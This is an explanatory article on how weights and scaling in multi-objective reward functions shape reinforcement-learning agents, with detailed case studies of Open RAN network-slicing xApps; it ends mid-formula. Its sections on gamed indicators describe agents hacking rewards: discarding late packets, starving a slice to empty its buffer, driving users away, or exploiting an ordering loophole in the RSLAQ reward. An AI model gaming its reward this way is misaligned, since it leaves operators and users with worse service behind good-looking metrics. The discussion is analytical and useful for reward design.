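# Reward functions built from weighted performance indicators in deep reinforcement learning

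## How the weights in a reward function choose between objectives

A weighted reward function combines several measurements of a system into one number, so that a learning program can pursue several goals at once. Engineers use these functions to train software that runs mobile networks, ranks advertisements and writes text. They choose measures of the system's performance, multiply each by a weight and add the results. The weights determine how much of one goal the program gives up to get more of another.

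The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, which gives a probability to each action in every state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later ones counted a little less, and training changes the policy to raise the average return. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or estimates the returns. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, explain that network engineers like the approach because the agent can work from a large set of measurements without needing a full model of traffic and radio conditions or a label for the right action in each situation.

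A key performance indicator (KPI) is a measured quantity that an operator uses to judge how a system is doing. Zhou, Xin and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Deterministic Policy Gradients and Its Application in 5G Massive MIMO Networks*, trained an agent on two of them in a simulated city district with four base stations. The agent changed the tilt of the antennas and the thresholds at which a phone switches from one cell to the next. One KPI was total throughput, in bits per second. The other was the load on the busiest cell, in resource blocks, the portions of radio capacity that a base station hands out to users. Throughput should rise and peak load should fall, so the load enters with a minus sign. Side by side, the two scores make up the reward vector. The weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation, collapses a reward vector into a single reward:

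r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the scores and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change any ranking, so by convention the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Engineers call such a set of weights a preference vector. Zhou and colleagues started with throughput plus λ times the load score and divided by 1 + λ, which gives weights of 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). For example, if λ is 3, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

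Much of the formula's appeal is practical. The average return on the combined reward equals the weighted sum of the average returns on the separate scores, so an engineer can use the combined reward with any standard algorithm. Many of these algorithms depend on this property, and Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that non-linear ways of combining the scores generally break it.

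Combining the objectives into a weighted sum loses information. Two different combinations of throughput and load can add up to the same reward, and an agent that receives only the total cannot tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues suspected that this could keep training from settling down. They kept the reward as a vector, trained one network to estimate future throughput and another to estimate future load, and combined the two estimates when they updated the policy. In their simulations, this did better than training on the sum.

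### Why a weight needs a unit and a range

The effect of a weight in a reward function depends on the units of the indicator it multiplies. Suppose a network agent can learn either of two policies. The first delivers 50 megabits per second with a delay of 0.02 seconds, and the second delivers 45 megabits per second with a delay of 0.01 seconds. The reward is throughput minus delay, each with a weight of one. With delay in seconds, the first policy scores higher, 49.98 to 44.99. Recording delay in milliseconds instead multiplies its effective weight by 1,000, so the second policy scores higher, 35 to 30, even though the stated weights and the network's behavior haven't changed.

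Real KPIs can differ greatly in scale. In the district that Zhou and colleagues simulated, about 80 users each wanted one megabit per second, so raw throughput would be tens of millions of bits per second, while a cell had only 100 resource blocks to fill. With equal weights on the raw numbers, peak load would hardly affect the reward. They shifted and rescaled the rewards before training and found that this helped the agent learn.

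Even when the units are right, the weights need to account for how widely each indicator varies. Decision analysts, who use the same weighted sum to rank options such as military bases, have known this for decades. In *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, Parnell and Trainor (2009) argue that a weight has to reflect both how much a measure matters and how far the options differ on it. They call this a "swing weight" because the analyst asks what it is worth to swing a measure from its worst level to its best. They write that weights based on importance alone have "no mathematical definition". The British government's guidance for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to the family, but if every car on the list is about equally safe,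 safety should get a low weight because it doesn't help them choose between the cars.

Reinforcement learning makes the analyst's job harder. The car buyer can read the range of each measure off the available cars, but an agent's options are policies, most of which do not exist until training produces them, so nobody knows beforehand how far delay can fall or throughput can rise. The range also changes as the agent improves, a problem that *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes for reinforcement learning in general.

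Engineers handle differences in scale between objectives in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption. The simplest is to multiply each objective by a fixed factor. *MOON-RL* (2026), a method for design problems, bases these factors on the objectives' ranges in a small set of feasible designs. In one test problem, the factors are 0.1 for one objective and 20 for the other. The approach works as long as the small set resembles the designs the agent later finds.

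Min-max scaling maps each KPI x onto the interval from 0 to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

With equal weights, the formula treats a full swing on one KPI as equal to a full swing on another, whether or not anybody considers them equally important. It also assumes that the extremes are known and typical. If delays run from 10 to 20 milliseconds, each millisecond counts for a tenth of the scale. A single burst at 110 milliseconds widens the range so that each millisecond counts for only a hundredth, and delay loses nine tenths of its effective weight. The formula also assumes a linear scale, whereas a fuller analysis would allow for diminishing returns, according to the British guidance. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the minimum and maximum only over recorded runs with similar preference vectors. This avoids comparing unlike runs,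 although the same raw score may then count for more under one set of preferences than under another.

Standardisation subtracts a KPI's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a typical fluctuation counts the same for every KPI. It works well when the scores follow a bell curve, but *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as fragile when rewards are binary, tied, skewed or prone to outliers. If attempts at a yes-or-no reward succeed half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a success scores two units above a failure after standardisation. If success comes once in a hundred attempts, the gap grows to about ten units, so rarer successes get more weight. If every attempt gets the same result, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined.

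Sometimes the original scale was deliberate. A robotics engineer may have made the reward for staying upright ten times larger than the one for smooth movement, and standardising each term separately would erase that decision. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids this by dividing all the terms by one common number, which keeps the total at a steady size and leaves the ratios alone. (The method works on "advantages", estimates of how much better an action is than usual, instead of on the rewards themselves.)

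The weights have to trade off returns, and the step-by-step variation in a KPI is a poor guide to those. A KPI can fluctuate from second to second for reasons the agent can't control while its long-run average barely differs between policies, and a steadier KPI can differ a lot between them. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) also argues that dividing rewards by their standard deviation ignores any constant offset in them and how far ahead the agent looks. Clipping, which caps every reward at a fixed size, is cruder still. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, it makes the agent maximise how often rewards arrive instead of their sum.

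A reward function can also score an indicator against a target instead of in direct proportion to its value. In *ORAN-GUIDE* (2025), a method for dividing network capacity among services, a service that exactly meets its target gets an intermediate score of 1. The score rises linearly above the target and decays exponentially below it. Two constants set the steepness on either side, so the designer can make a shortfall lower the score more than an equal surplus raises it. This approach assumes that the target is set correctly. Hard thresholds can also lead to poor policies when outcomes depend on chance. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small example in which the agent must reach a minimum on one objective and then save as much time as possible. The agent ends up with a policy whose average result is dominated, meaning that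 another available policy does at least as well on both objectives and better on one.

Some engineers leave absolute requirements out of the weighted sum. Lu and colleagues describe network studies that treat limits on delay or on breaches of service contracts as explicit constraints, because even a heavily weighted penalty term does not guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit.

### Trade-offs that no weighting selects

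Even with perfect scaling, a weighted sum misses some reasonable compromises. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available policy dominates, so improving one objective along it always means worsening another.

Three policies for a hypothetical network are scored out of ten for speed and for responsiveness. The speed-first policy scores (10, 0), the response-first policy (0, 10) and the compromise (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto front, including the compromise, because it is more responsive than the speed-first policy and faster than the response-first policy. Their weighted sums are as follows.

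| Weight on speed | Speed-first (10, 0) | Response-first (0, 10) | Compromise (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

No weighting makes the compromise the best policy, so trying a finer grid of weights would not help. If w is the weight on speed, the extreme policies score 10w and 10(1 − w). These add up to 10, so at least one is always 5 or more, while the compromise scores 4 for every w. As w rises from 0 to 1, the best policy stays at one extreme until w passes 0.5, then switches to the other. A compromise with scores of (6, 6) would be best for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. Geometrically, maximising a weighted sum finds only outcomes on the upper-right boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. Here that boundary is the straight line between the two extremes,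 and (4, 4) lies below it.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine loses a point for every step and the richer treasures lie further away. Their version had ten Pareto-optimal outcomes on a front that curves inwards. They trained a simple table-based agent with 11 weightings, from all weight on one objective to all weight on the other in steps of 0.1. The weighted sum ended with two of the ten outcomes, the nearest treasure and the furthest. Chebyshev scalarisation, a non-linear rule that scores an action by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, ended with three. Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and keeps track of many undominated outcomes, found nine.

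A high summary score can hide missing trade-offs. Researchers often grade a set of outcomes by its hypervolume, the area (or volume) of score space that the set dominates. In that experiment, the two extremes alone had a hypervolume of 777.66, which is 97 per cent of the true front's 801.84, even though they left out eight of its ten trade-offs.

Deep Sea Treasure is a toy problem, and Shah and Jeewa chose this version for the awkward shape of its front. In their other test, a grid of rooms with three objectives and an unknown front, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, although 64 weightings produced at most 14 distinct outcomes. How much a weighted sum misses therefore depends on the shape of the front, which an engineer rarely knows for a new system.

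### When an average will do

The result changes if the agent may act at random. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the network runs speed-first or response-first. Over a year the scores average (5, 5), which beats the compromise's (4, 4) on both objectives, so the compromise is no longer on the Pareto front when scores are averaged. Random choice fills in such dents in the front, which is why some theoretical results are more favorable to weighted sums than the experiment is. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can reach every (weakly) Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, and *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a similar result.

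At equal weights, speed-first, response-first and every mixture of the two score 5. The weighted sum therefore does not favour the even mixture, and an algorithm that stops at the first optimal policy it finds may well return speed-first or response-first instead.

According to Hayes and colleagues, whether the operator should want the mixture depends on whether the people affected care about the average outcome or about each single one. A commuter with flexible starting times can accept a route that is sometimes late, because early days make up for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, every journey has to be on time. A patient usually gets one course of treatment and would object to having the medicine chosen at random. People downstream of a dam would not want a policy that occasionally drains the reservoir, however good its other outcomes.

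When the operator's preferences are nonlinear, the choice of policy can depend on whether the preferences are applied before or after averaging. Suppose the operator judges the network by the worse of its two scores. Applied to the coin-toss policy's yearly averages, this rule gives 5, which beats the compromise policy's 4. Applied to each day and then averaged, it gives 0, because one of the scores is zero every day, and the compromise wins. Hayes and colleagues call the first calculation scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. The two always agree for a linear weighted sum, so an engineer who uses one doesn't have to ask which the operator meant. The coin toss may be fine for a background data service that customers judge over a month, but an emergency line needs the compromise's steady (4, 4).

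### Who sets the weights

Somebody or something has to choose the numbers, and there are four common arrangements.

A designer can fix the weights once, before training. *ACCoRD* (2026) trains an agent to settle conflicts between the control programs of a mobile network. The agent's reward falls when more phones switch back and forth between cells, more radio links fail or more calls are blocked. The designers normalised the three counts and gave each a weight of 1.0, a setting they describe as balanced. That balance depends on the normalisation, and a subscriber might find a blocked call much worse than a needless switch between cells.

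Designers rarely get the weights right the first time. They train the agent, watch what it does, adjust the rewards and train again until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind. For instance, doubling the reward for a power plant's output does not necessarily double the output. They also object that engineers end up making decisions that belong to others, such as how a government wants to balance irrigation against flood risk. The process can also miss better policies. In their example, a clutch had to engage both quickly and smoothly. A hand-made reward gave acceptable results, but a later study that compared several ways of combining the two goals found better policies.

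An operator can change the weights while the system runs. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) presents a network that takes the current weights as an input. With this weight-conditioned policy, one trained agent can follow changing priorities without retraining.

The designer can write a rule that updates the weights during training instead of setting them by hand. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), a method for training a medical language model on several rewards, first puts the rewards on a common scale. It estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation from the model's answers before this stage of training begins, then keeps those figures fixed so that the scale stays the same while the weights change. The drawback is that the scale reflects the model as it was at the start of the stage. An updating rule can also use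 fixed priorities. *Task Specific Sharpness Aware O-RAN Resource Management using Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives priorities of 1 to mobile broadband, 0.5 to large fleets of connected devices and 2 to services that need very fast and reliable links, then computes the weights from these priorities and each service's measured performance.

Finally, another agent can choose the weights. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes such a system from the equipment maker Ericsson. The operator states a goal in ordinary words, and an agent built on small language models translates it into a formal optimisation problem. A second agent searches for the preference vector that best meets the goal, and a controller acts on that vector. If the network makes an unwelcome trade-off, the fault could lie in the operator's wording, the translation or the search, and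 there may be no weight that a person wrote down.

### Wrong weights and gamed indicators

No matter who sets the weights, the agent trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective, what its designers want. Goodhart's law is a general warning about such proxies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give its familiar wording in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law goes back to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularized, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

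Reward hacking occurs when a trained agent's behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true objective. Wang and colleagues describe how it tends to develop in language models. Early in training, a higher proxy reward goes with better work. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, of which the people who built the measure had few examples, and a higher proxy reward no longer goes with better work. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows the typical pattern as two curves that rise together until the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising.

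Saying that an agent lowers performance on the true objective requires a point of comparison, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes using the behaviour of a baseline policy. For example, in a traffic simulation where the true objective is to shorten total commuting time, an agent that scores well on its proxy is hacking the reward if commutes take longer in total than under typical human driving.

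A reward function is misweighted when it has the right indicators but the wrong relative weights. An agent can then score well and still disappoint its operator. Suppose a network agent raises throughput by 10%, but video calls begin to stutter. The delay indicator rises, as it should, and both indicators are accurate. The agent has made a trade-off that the weights favor but the operator dislikes, so the remedy is to give delay a larger weight.

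If the delay KPI averages only over delivered packets, the agent can learn to discard any packet that is running late. Measured delay then falls, but call quality gets worse. A larger weight on delay makes the agent discard more packets, while a smaller one makes it discard fewer but also gives it less reason to reduce delay. Changing the weight therefore doesn't fix the problem. The indicator itself has to change so that it tracks the goal again, for example by counting a discarded packet as a very late one.

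Badly chosen weights and reward hacking can overlap. A weight can be so wrong that the true objective falls while the weighted sum rises, which meets the definition of reward hacking even though every indicator is accurate. Researchers have a formal test for whether a given proxy can be hacked. Forgetting to measure a goal is another borderline case, because it amounts to giving that goal a weight of zero. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising a proxy with such an omission can, under certain assumptions, lead to arbitrarily bad results. A failed attempt at reweighting doesn't prove that the agent is gaming an indicator, since the operator may want the (4, 4) compromise, which no weight will select.

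Keeping the separate scores makes the diagnosis easier. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. Using a single reward, the robot can report only that swerving would have lowered the expected total by 3.451. If it keeps separate scores, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then see whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight. Separate scores help less when an indicator is being gamed, because the gamed indicator looks best in the log. To detect the gaming, the operator of the network above needs a measurement outside the reward, such as complaints from callers or a sample of recorded calls.

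## Sharing a mobile network between services with fixed weights

A base station has limited radio capacity, and the devices that share it have different needs. Streaming a film requires a high data rate, a smart meter exchanges only short messages but must do so reliably, and a collision warning must reach a car almost at once. Network slicing lets an operator run several virtual networks, called slices, on the same equipment, each with its own share of the capacity. Researchers usually work with three: a broadband slice for streaming and downloads, a sensor slice for meters and other small connected devices, and a low-latency slice for urgent traffic.

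A permanent division wastes capacity whenever one slice has little traffic, so researchers train agents to change the division as traffic changes. They can install these agents in Open RAN. The radio access network (RAN) connects phones to the operator's core systems, and was traditionally a closed package from one manufacturer. Open RAN adds open interfaces, through which other suppliers' programs can read measurements and change settings. Lu and colleagues distinguish rApps, which handle long-term policy, from xApps, which act in less than a second. The agents that divide capacity between slices are xApps.

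### From an operator's intent to a reward

Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN*, compared 12 xApps that combine the goals of all three slices in one weighted sum. *PandORA* (2024) extends the comparison to 23 agents and automates their design. An operator writes an "intent", a short structured file that lists the slices, the indicators that count towards each slice's reward, the weights, and the settings the agent may change. In a simplified example, the weights are 0.5 for broadband, 0.25 for sensors and −1 for the low-latency slice. The software uses this file to assemble a training set, train the agent and package it as an xApp.

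Open RAN specifications do not allow untrained models on a network, so the agents learn offline. Both studies used the same public dataset, about 8 gigabytes of measurements from 89 hours of experiments with up to seven base stations and 42 users. The researchers then tested the trained agents on Colosseum, a wireless network emulator. It connects real servers and radios through hardware that imitates the fading, interference and signal loss of a chosen place, in this case part of Rome. The main test network had one base station and six users, two in each slice.

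The base station had 50 resource blocks to hand out. Some agents chose how many blocks each slice received, from a list of 16 permitted divisions. Others chose the scheduling rule that shares a slice's blocks among its users, with three rules for each of three slices and so 27 combinations. A third group controlled both. All of them trained on a reward of this form:

R = Σₜ γᵗ (w₁r₁,ₜ + w₂r₂,ₜ + w₃r₃,ₜ)

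At each step t, r₁ is the average throughput of the broadband users, r₂ is the average number of packets sent to the sensors, and r₃ is the average number of bytes waiting for the low-latency users. The weight w₃ is negative because a shorter queue is better. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. A reward five steps away counts for about 3% of its full value with γ at 0.5, and about 95% with γ at 0.99.

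The default weights are 72.0440333 for broadband, 0.229357798 for sensors and 0.00005 for the waiting bytes (the published table leaves out the minus sign). Much of the difference in size comes from the units.

### Bytes in the buffer as a stand-in for delay

The reward for the low-latency slice uses the number of bytes waiting in the base station's transmission buffer as a substitute for delay. The base station can count these bytes, but only the receiver can measure how long a packet takes to reach an application. Packets wait longer in longer queues, so fewer waiting bytes usually mean less delay.

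The delay caused by a queue of a given size depends on how fast it empties. A queue of 10,000 bytes takes 80 milliseconds to clear at one megabit per second and 8 milliseconds at ten. An agent given only the byte count treats both as equally bad. The count also excludes delay elsewhere on the route, such as in the core network or on the receiving device.

A more serious problem is that poor service can also shorten a buffer. Fewer bytes wait at the base station if a phone loses its connection, an application sends less in response to the poor service, or packets are discarded. An agent that caused these effects would be hacking its reward. These xApps cannot discard packets directly, but they can give a slice too little capacity.

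In the Colosseum tests, the median low-latency buffer was zero bytes for almost every agent, so it could not show which agent served urgent traffic best. *PandORA* reports one exception, a median of 52 bytes in a test with moving users and heavier traffic. Rare delays also have little effect on a median, though they matter a great deal to an ultra-reliable service.

The buffers probably stayed empty because low-latency users generated only 89.3 kilobits per second and every permitted division of the 50 blocks gave their slice at least five, whatever its weight. The weights contributed little. At a weight of 0.00005, the longest queue on record, 20,186 bytes, reduced the agent's reward by about one point, the same as losing 0.014 megabits per second (Mbps) of broadband.

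### Two agents with the same weights

The broadband and sensor slices did compete. Under the default weights, the agent with the highest broadband throughput delivered a median of 4.168 Mbps and 16 sensor packets. The agent with the most sensor packets delivered 37, more than twice as many, but only 3.636 Mbps, about 13% less.

Both agents trained with the same weights, so the weights did not cause this difference. The first agent controlled both scheduling and the division of blocks and had a discount factor of 0.5, while the second controlled only the division and had a discount factor of 0.99. From the results alone, an engineer might wrongly conclude that the second agent's designers had put more weight on sensors.

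The trade-off between the slices also depended on the learning algorithm. Both agents above used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. *PandORA* also tested a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Among the DQN agents, the one that controlled only the division of blocks performed best on both broadband and sensors, so choosing it involved no trade-off between the two. But its broadband throughput was 2.733 Mbps, well below that of either PPO agent.

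### Raising the sensor weight

Since the sensors had lost out to broadband, Tsampazi and colleagues trained a further set of agents with a sensor weight of 1.5. They left the other two weights alone. Each weight in the new set is a priority number divided by the largest value on record for that indicator:

- Broadband: 1,000 / 13.88 Mbps ≈ 72.04
- Sensors: 456 / 304 packets = 1.5
- Low latency: −1 / 20,186 bytes ≈ −0.00005

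These divisions also confirm that throughput is in Mbps, since the broadband weight of 72.04 would be about 0.00007 if throughput were in bits per second. On this scale, the full range of throughput is worth 1,000 points. The full range of sensor packets is worth 456, up from about 70 under the default weight. The researchers describe this increase as sixfold, though the ratio is about 6.5.

By a rough calculation, raising the sensor weight from its default to 1.5 should not change which of the two agents above scores higher. Suppose the weights apply directly to the agents' median throughputs and packet counts. The third term drops out because the buffers are empty. The broadband-first agent delivers 0.532 Mbps more, worth 0.532 × 72.04 ≈ 38.3 points. The sensor-first agent delivers 21 more packets, worth 4.8 points at the default weight and 31.5 at 1.5. It scores higher only when the sensor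 weight exceeds 38.3 / 21, or about 1.83.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses medians from the tests, whereas the real training reward adds up discounted averages over time. Still, it suggests that even a sixfold increase was too small to make the sensor-first agent the better of the two.

The researchers retrained the agent that controls both scheduling and division, with a discount factor of 0.5. Its sensor packets rose from 16 to 21 (31.25%), and its broadband throughput also rose, from 4.168 to 4.208 Mbps (about 1%). The low-latency buffers stayed empty. Among the agents with the new weights, the one with the best broadband throughput still did poorly on sensors.

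A heavier sensor weight should move an agent along the Pareto front, giving more sensor packets in exchange for less broadband. Here both increased, so the original agent cannot have been on the front. The retrained agent also has a higher median score under the original weights (308.0 points against 303.9), so the first training run had not found the best policy for those weights. The new weights may have made learning easier, or the difference may be chance, since two training runs with identical weights can also produce different policies.

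Other design changes helped the sensors more than the new weight did. The table applies both sets of weights to the medians of five PPO agents from the two studies.

| Agent controls | Discount factor | Sensor weight in training | Network reports every | Broadband (Mbps) | Sensor packets | Score at 0.229 | Score at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and division | 0.5 | 0.229 | 1 s | 4.168 | 16 | 303.9 | 324.3 |
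| Scheduling and division | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 s | 4.208 | 21 | 308.0 | 334.7 |
| Scheduling and division | 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.25 s | 4.140 | 25 | 304.0 | 335.8 |
| Division only | 0.5 | 0.229 | 1 s | 4.114 | 26 | 302.4 | 335.4 |
| Division only | 0.99 | 0.229 | 1 s | 3.636 | 37 | 270.4 | 317.5 |

Reporting measurements four times as often added nine sensor packets without any change to the reward, and taking scheduling away from the agent added ten. Both agents lost a little broadband throughput. Scored with the new weights, both do slightly better than the agent trained with them, but by about the value of one packet or less.

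In another test in *PandORA*, the researchers replaced the sensor packet count in the reward with the share of requested resource blocks that the sensor slice received, a number between 0 and 1, and gave it a weight of 0.5. The sensor term could then add at most 0.5 to the reward, whereas 16 packets had added 3.7 under the default weights. Sensor packets nevertheless rose from 16 to 22, and broadband throughput fell. Weights alone can't easily explain this result, and the choice of indicator evidently affected what the agent learned.

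A later test at a new location was inconclusive. The agent with the default weights delivered more sensor packets than the one with the higher sensor weight, but it also received measurements from the network four times as often. Tsampazi and colleagues conclude that suitable weights and rewards can reduce the competition between slices. Their experiment is consistent with this, but it compares only two values of one weight, which is too few to show how the trade-off changes with that weight.

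### Priorities, targets and thresholds

A linear reward keeps rising with throughput even after users get the rate they requested. The broadband users in the Colosseum test requested 4 Mbps, and the first agent already delivered 4.168 Mbps. Raising this to 4.208 Mbps adds 2.9 points to the reward, as much as 12 or 13 extra sensor packets at the default weight. Other researchers have therefore built rewards around service targets.

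*RSLAQ* (Yungaicela-Naula, Sharma and Scott-Hayward, 2025) derives its weights from a ranking. The operator ranks the low-latency slice first, broadband second and sensors third, and the system converts these ranks into weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The ranking doesn't specify how much more one slice matters than the next, so the conversion determines this, giving the top slice about one and a half times the weight of the bottom one. A sample policy in the same paper has the same order but weights of 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23.

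*RSLAQ* also uses the weights outside the reward. It gives half of the radio capacity to the slices in proportion to their weights, which guarantees them 20%, 16.7% and 13.3% of the total. The agent divides only the other half, so a low-priority slice keeps a minimum share even if the agent learns to neglect it.

The reward has three cases. If a slice misses a critical target, such as the minimum throughput for broadband or the maximum buffer for low-latency traffic, an outage occurs and the reward is the negative of that slice's weight. If the broadband slice exceeds its maximum throughput, the reward is zero, because the surplus capacity could have served someone else. Otherwise, the agent earns a weighted sum of throughput and buffer scores, plus a small bonus for a less resource-intensive scheduling rule.

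In simulations with 20 users, the researchers compared this agent with one that maximises a weighted sum, modelled on the 2023 study. With normal traffic, the weighted-sum agent gave the sensors much more throughput but missed the low-latency target. This supports the suspicion that light traffic had kept the Colosseum buffers empty, because the simulation had 1 megabit per second of low-latency traffic, compared with 89.3 kilobits per second on Colosseum. *RSLAQ* met its targets more than 95% of the time in the three easier scenarios and about 80% of the time under heavy traffic with stricter targets. At times there was too little capacity to meet the low-latency target, however the network was divided.

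*REAL* (Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues, 2025) gives each slice a score between −1 and 0. A slice that meets its target scores 0 and earns nothing for doing better. A broadband slice with three quarters of its target rate scores −0.25. The low-latency slice has a target delay of 500 milliseconds, so an average delay of 750 milliseconds scores −0.5 and an average of 1,000 scores −1. All three weights are 1, and the common range prevents differences in units from letting one slice dominate the others.

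Because the scores are clipped at −1, an average delay of one second earns the same score as an average delay of ten seconds, so an agent that cannot get below one second gains no immediate reward from preventing ten. Delay scores −1 at twice its target, while broadband scores −1 only when no data arrives, so weighting these scores equally is also a choice about priorities. The delay target is lenient for urgent traffic, for which the sample policy in *RSLAQ* sets a limit of 5 milliseconds.

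A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, replaces the sharp corner at the target with a gradual slope. Nagib, Abou-zeid and Hassanein (2023), in *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing*, use one for voice calls, virtual-reality (VR) gaming and video. Each slice adds this amount to the reward:

w / (1 + e^(c₁(l − c₂)))

Here l is the slice's average latency, c₂ is its acceptable latency and c₁ sets the steepness of the curve. A slice whose average latency equals its acceptable latency contributes half its weight to the reward. The weights are 0.1 for voice, 0.7 for gaming and 0.2 for video, and the acceptable latencies are 10, 1 and 5 respectively.

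The curve is steepest at the target and nearly flat far from it, so a slice's influence on the reward depends on its performance. Suppose the steepness is 2 for every slice. If gaming latency is at 4, reducing it to 3 adds only 0.011 to the reward. Reducing voice latency from 10 to 9 adds 0.038, more than three times as much, although voice has a seventh of the weight. When gaming is far from its target, the agent gains more by reducing voice latency, which the operator may not have intended when ranking gaming first.

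*Task Specific Sharpness Aware O-RAN Resource Management using Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* also uses sigmoids, but its service priorities affect the steepness of the curve. If the steepness equalled the priority, going from the worst to the best service quality would add 0.38 points to the reward for a low-latency slice (priority 2), 0.23 for a broadband slice (priority 1) and 0.12 for a sensor slice (priority 0.5). A fourfold difference in priority would then become roughly a threefold difference in reward. When a slice falls below its minimum quality, the design subtracts a penalty instead of imposing a strict constraint.

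### Trade-offs, but no tests for gaming

All these designs produce trade-offs that an operator might dislike. Neither Tsampazi and colleagues nor *PandORA* reports a test for reward gaming, which would require measuring the real goal independently of the reward. Both evaluate the agents mainly by throughput, packet counts and buffer size, the same quantities that make up the reward. *PandORA* also reports the share of requested resource blocks that users received, which is a useful second measure for the broadband slice but does not measure delay.

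Yungaicela-Naula and colleagues test whether the agent meets its targets, but they too use the buffer to measure low-latency service. Their reward formula may have a loophole, because it lists the zero reward for excess broadband before the negative reward for an outage. If the software checks the conditions in that order, an agent that cannot avoid a low-latency outage could escape the penalty by also giving broadband too much capacity. The training reward was negative in the scenario with too little capacity, so either the agent did not find the loophole or the software checks for outages first.

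Barker and colleagues compare the delays and data rates of their agent with those of a DQN agent and four simpler methods, but they don't vary the weights or check whether the agent games the reward. Nagib and colleagues evaluate their agents by the reward itself, measuring how high it starts, how much it varies and how quickly it settles. An agent that had found a way to inflate the reward would score well on all three measures.

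That simulation offers one way to do so. Users leave after several unfulfilled requests, and the reward depends on the average latency within each slice, which may improve once the worst-served users have gone. Nagib and colleagues argue that the reward already accounts for unhappy users, because their high latency lowers it before they leave. Whether that loss outweighs the later gain depends on how long the agent benefits from a less crowded network. Counting departures alongside the reward would show whether agents learn to drive users away. On Colosseum, measuring delay and packet loss at the receivers would show whether an empty buffer means fast delivery.

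## Network controllers whose weights change while they run

The agents that divide capacity between slices keep the weights they trained with, but an operator's priorities change. Streaming matters most in the evening, a new contract may promise one customer shorter delays, and a failed server can make spare capacity more valuable than speed. The operator could retrain the agent for each new weighting, but a server fault may be over before training finishes. Keeping a stock of agents trained beforehand takes a lot of memory and covers only the weightings that somebody foresaw. According to Demirel and colleagues, a base station has a few hundred microseconds to make the quickest radio decisions for all its users, which leaves no time to switch between agents.

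Engineers have two main alternatives. They can use a weight-conditioned policy, which is a single agent that takes the current weights as an input, or a rule that raises or lowers a weight depending on whether the network stays within a limit.

### One network for every weighting

An ordinary deep Q-network takes the state as input and outputs a single estimated return for each action. Abels and colleagues' network also takes the current weights as input, and for each action it outputs a separate estimate for each objective. The agent multiplies each estimate by its objective's weight, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total.

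Suppose the estimates for throughput and responsiveness are (10, 2) for action A and (6, 7) for action B. A has the higher weighted sum, 8.4 to 6.2, when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but B has the higher sum, 6.7 to 4.4, when they change to 0.3 and 0.7.

The estimates also depend on the weights, because the return from an action depends on what the agent does next, which the weights affect. Abels and colleagues tried a simpler agent that learned the best achievable return for each objective separately and then combined these estimates. It performed poorly because each estimate was correct only if the agent pursued that one objective from then on.

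To train the network, the agent stores each step it takes: the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state. For a stored step and a set of weights w, the network should predict

y = r + γ Q(s′, a*, w)

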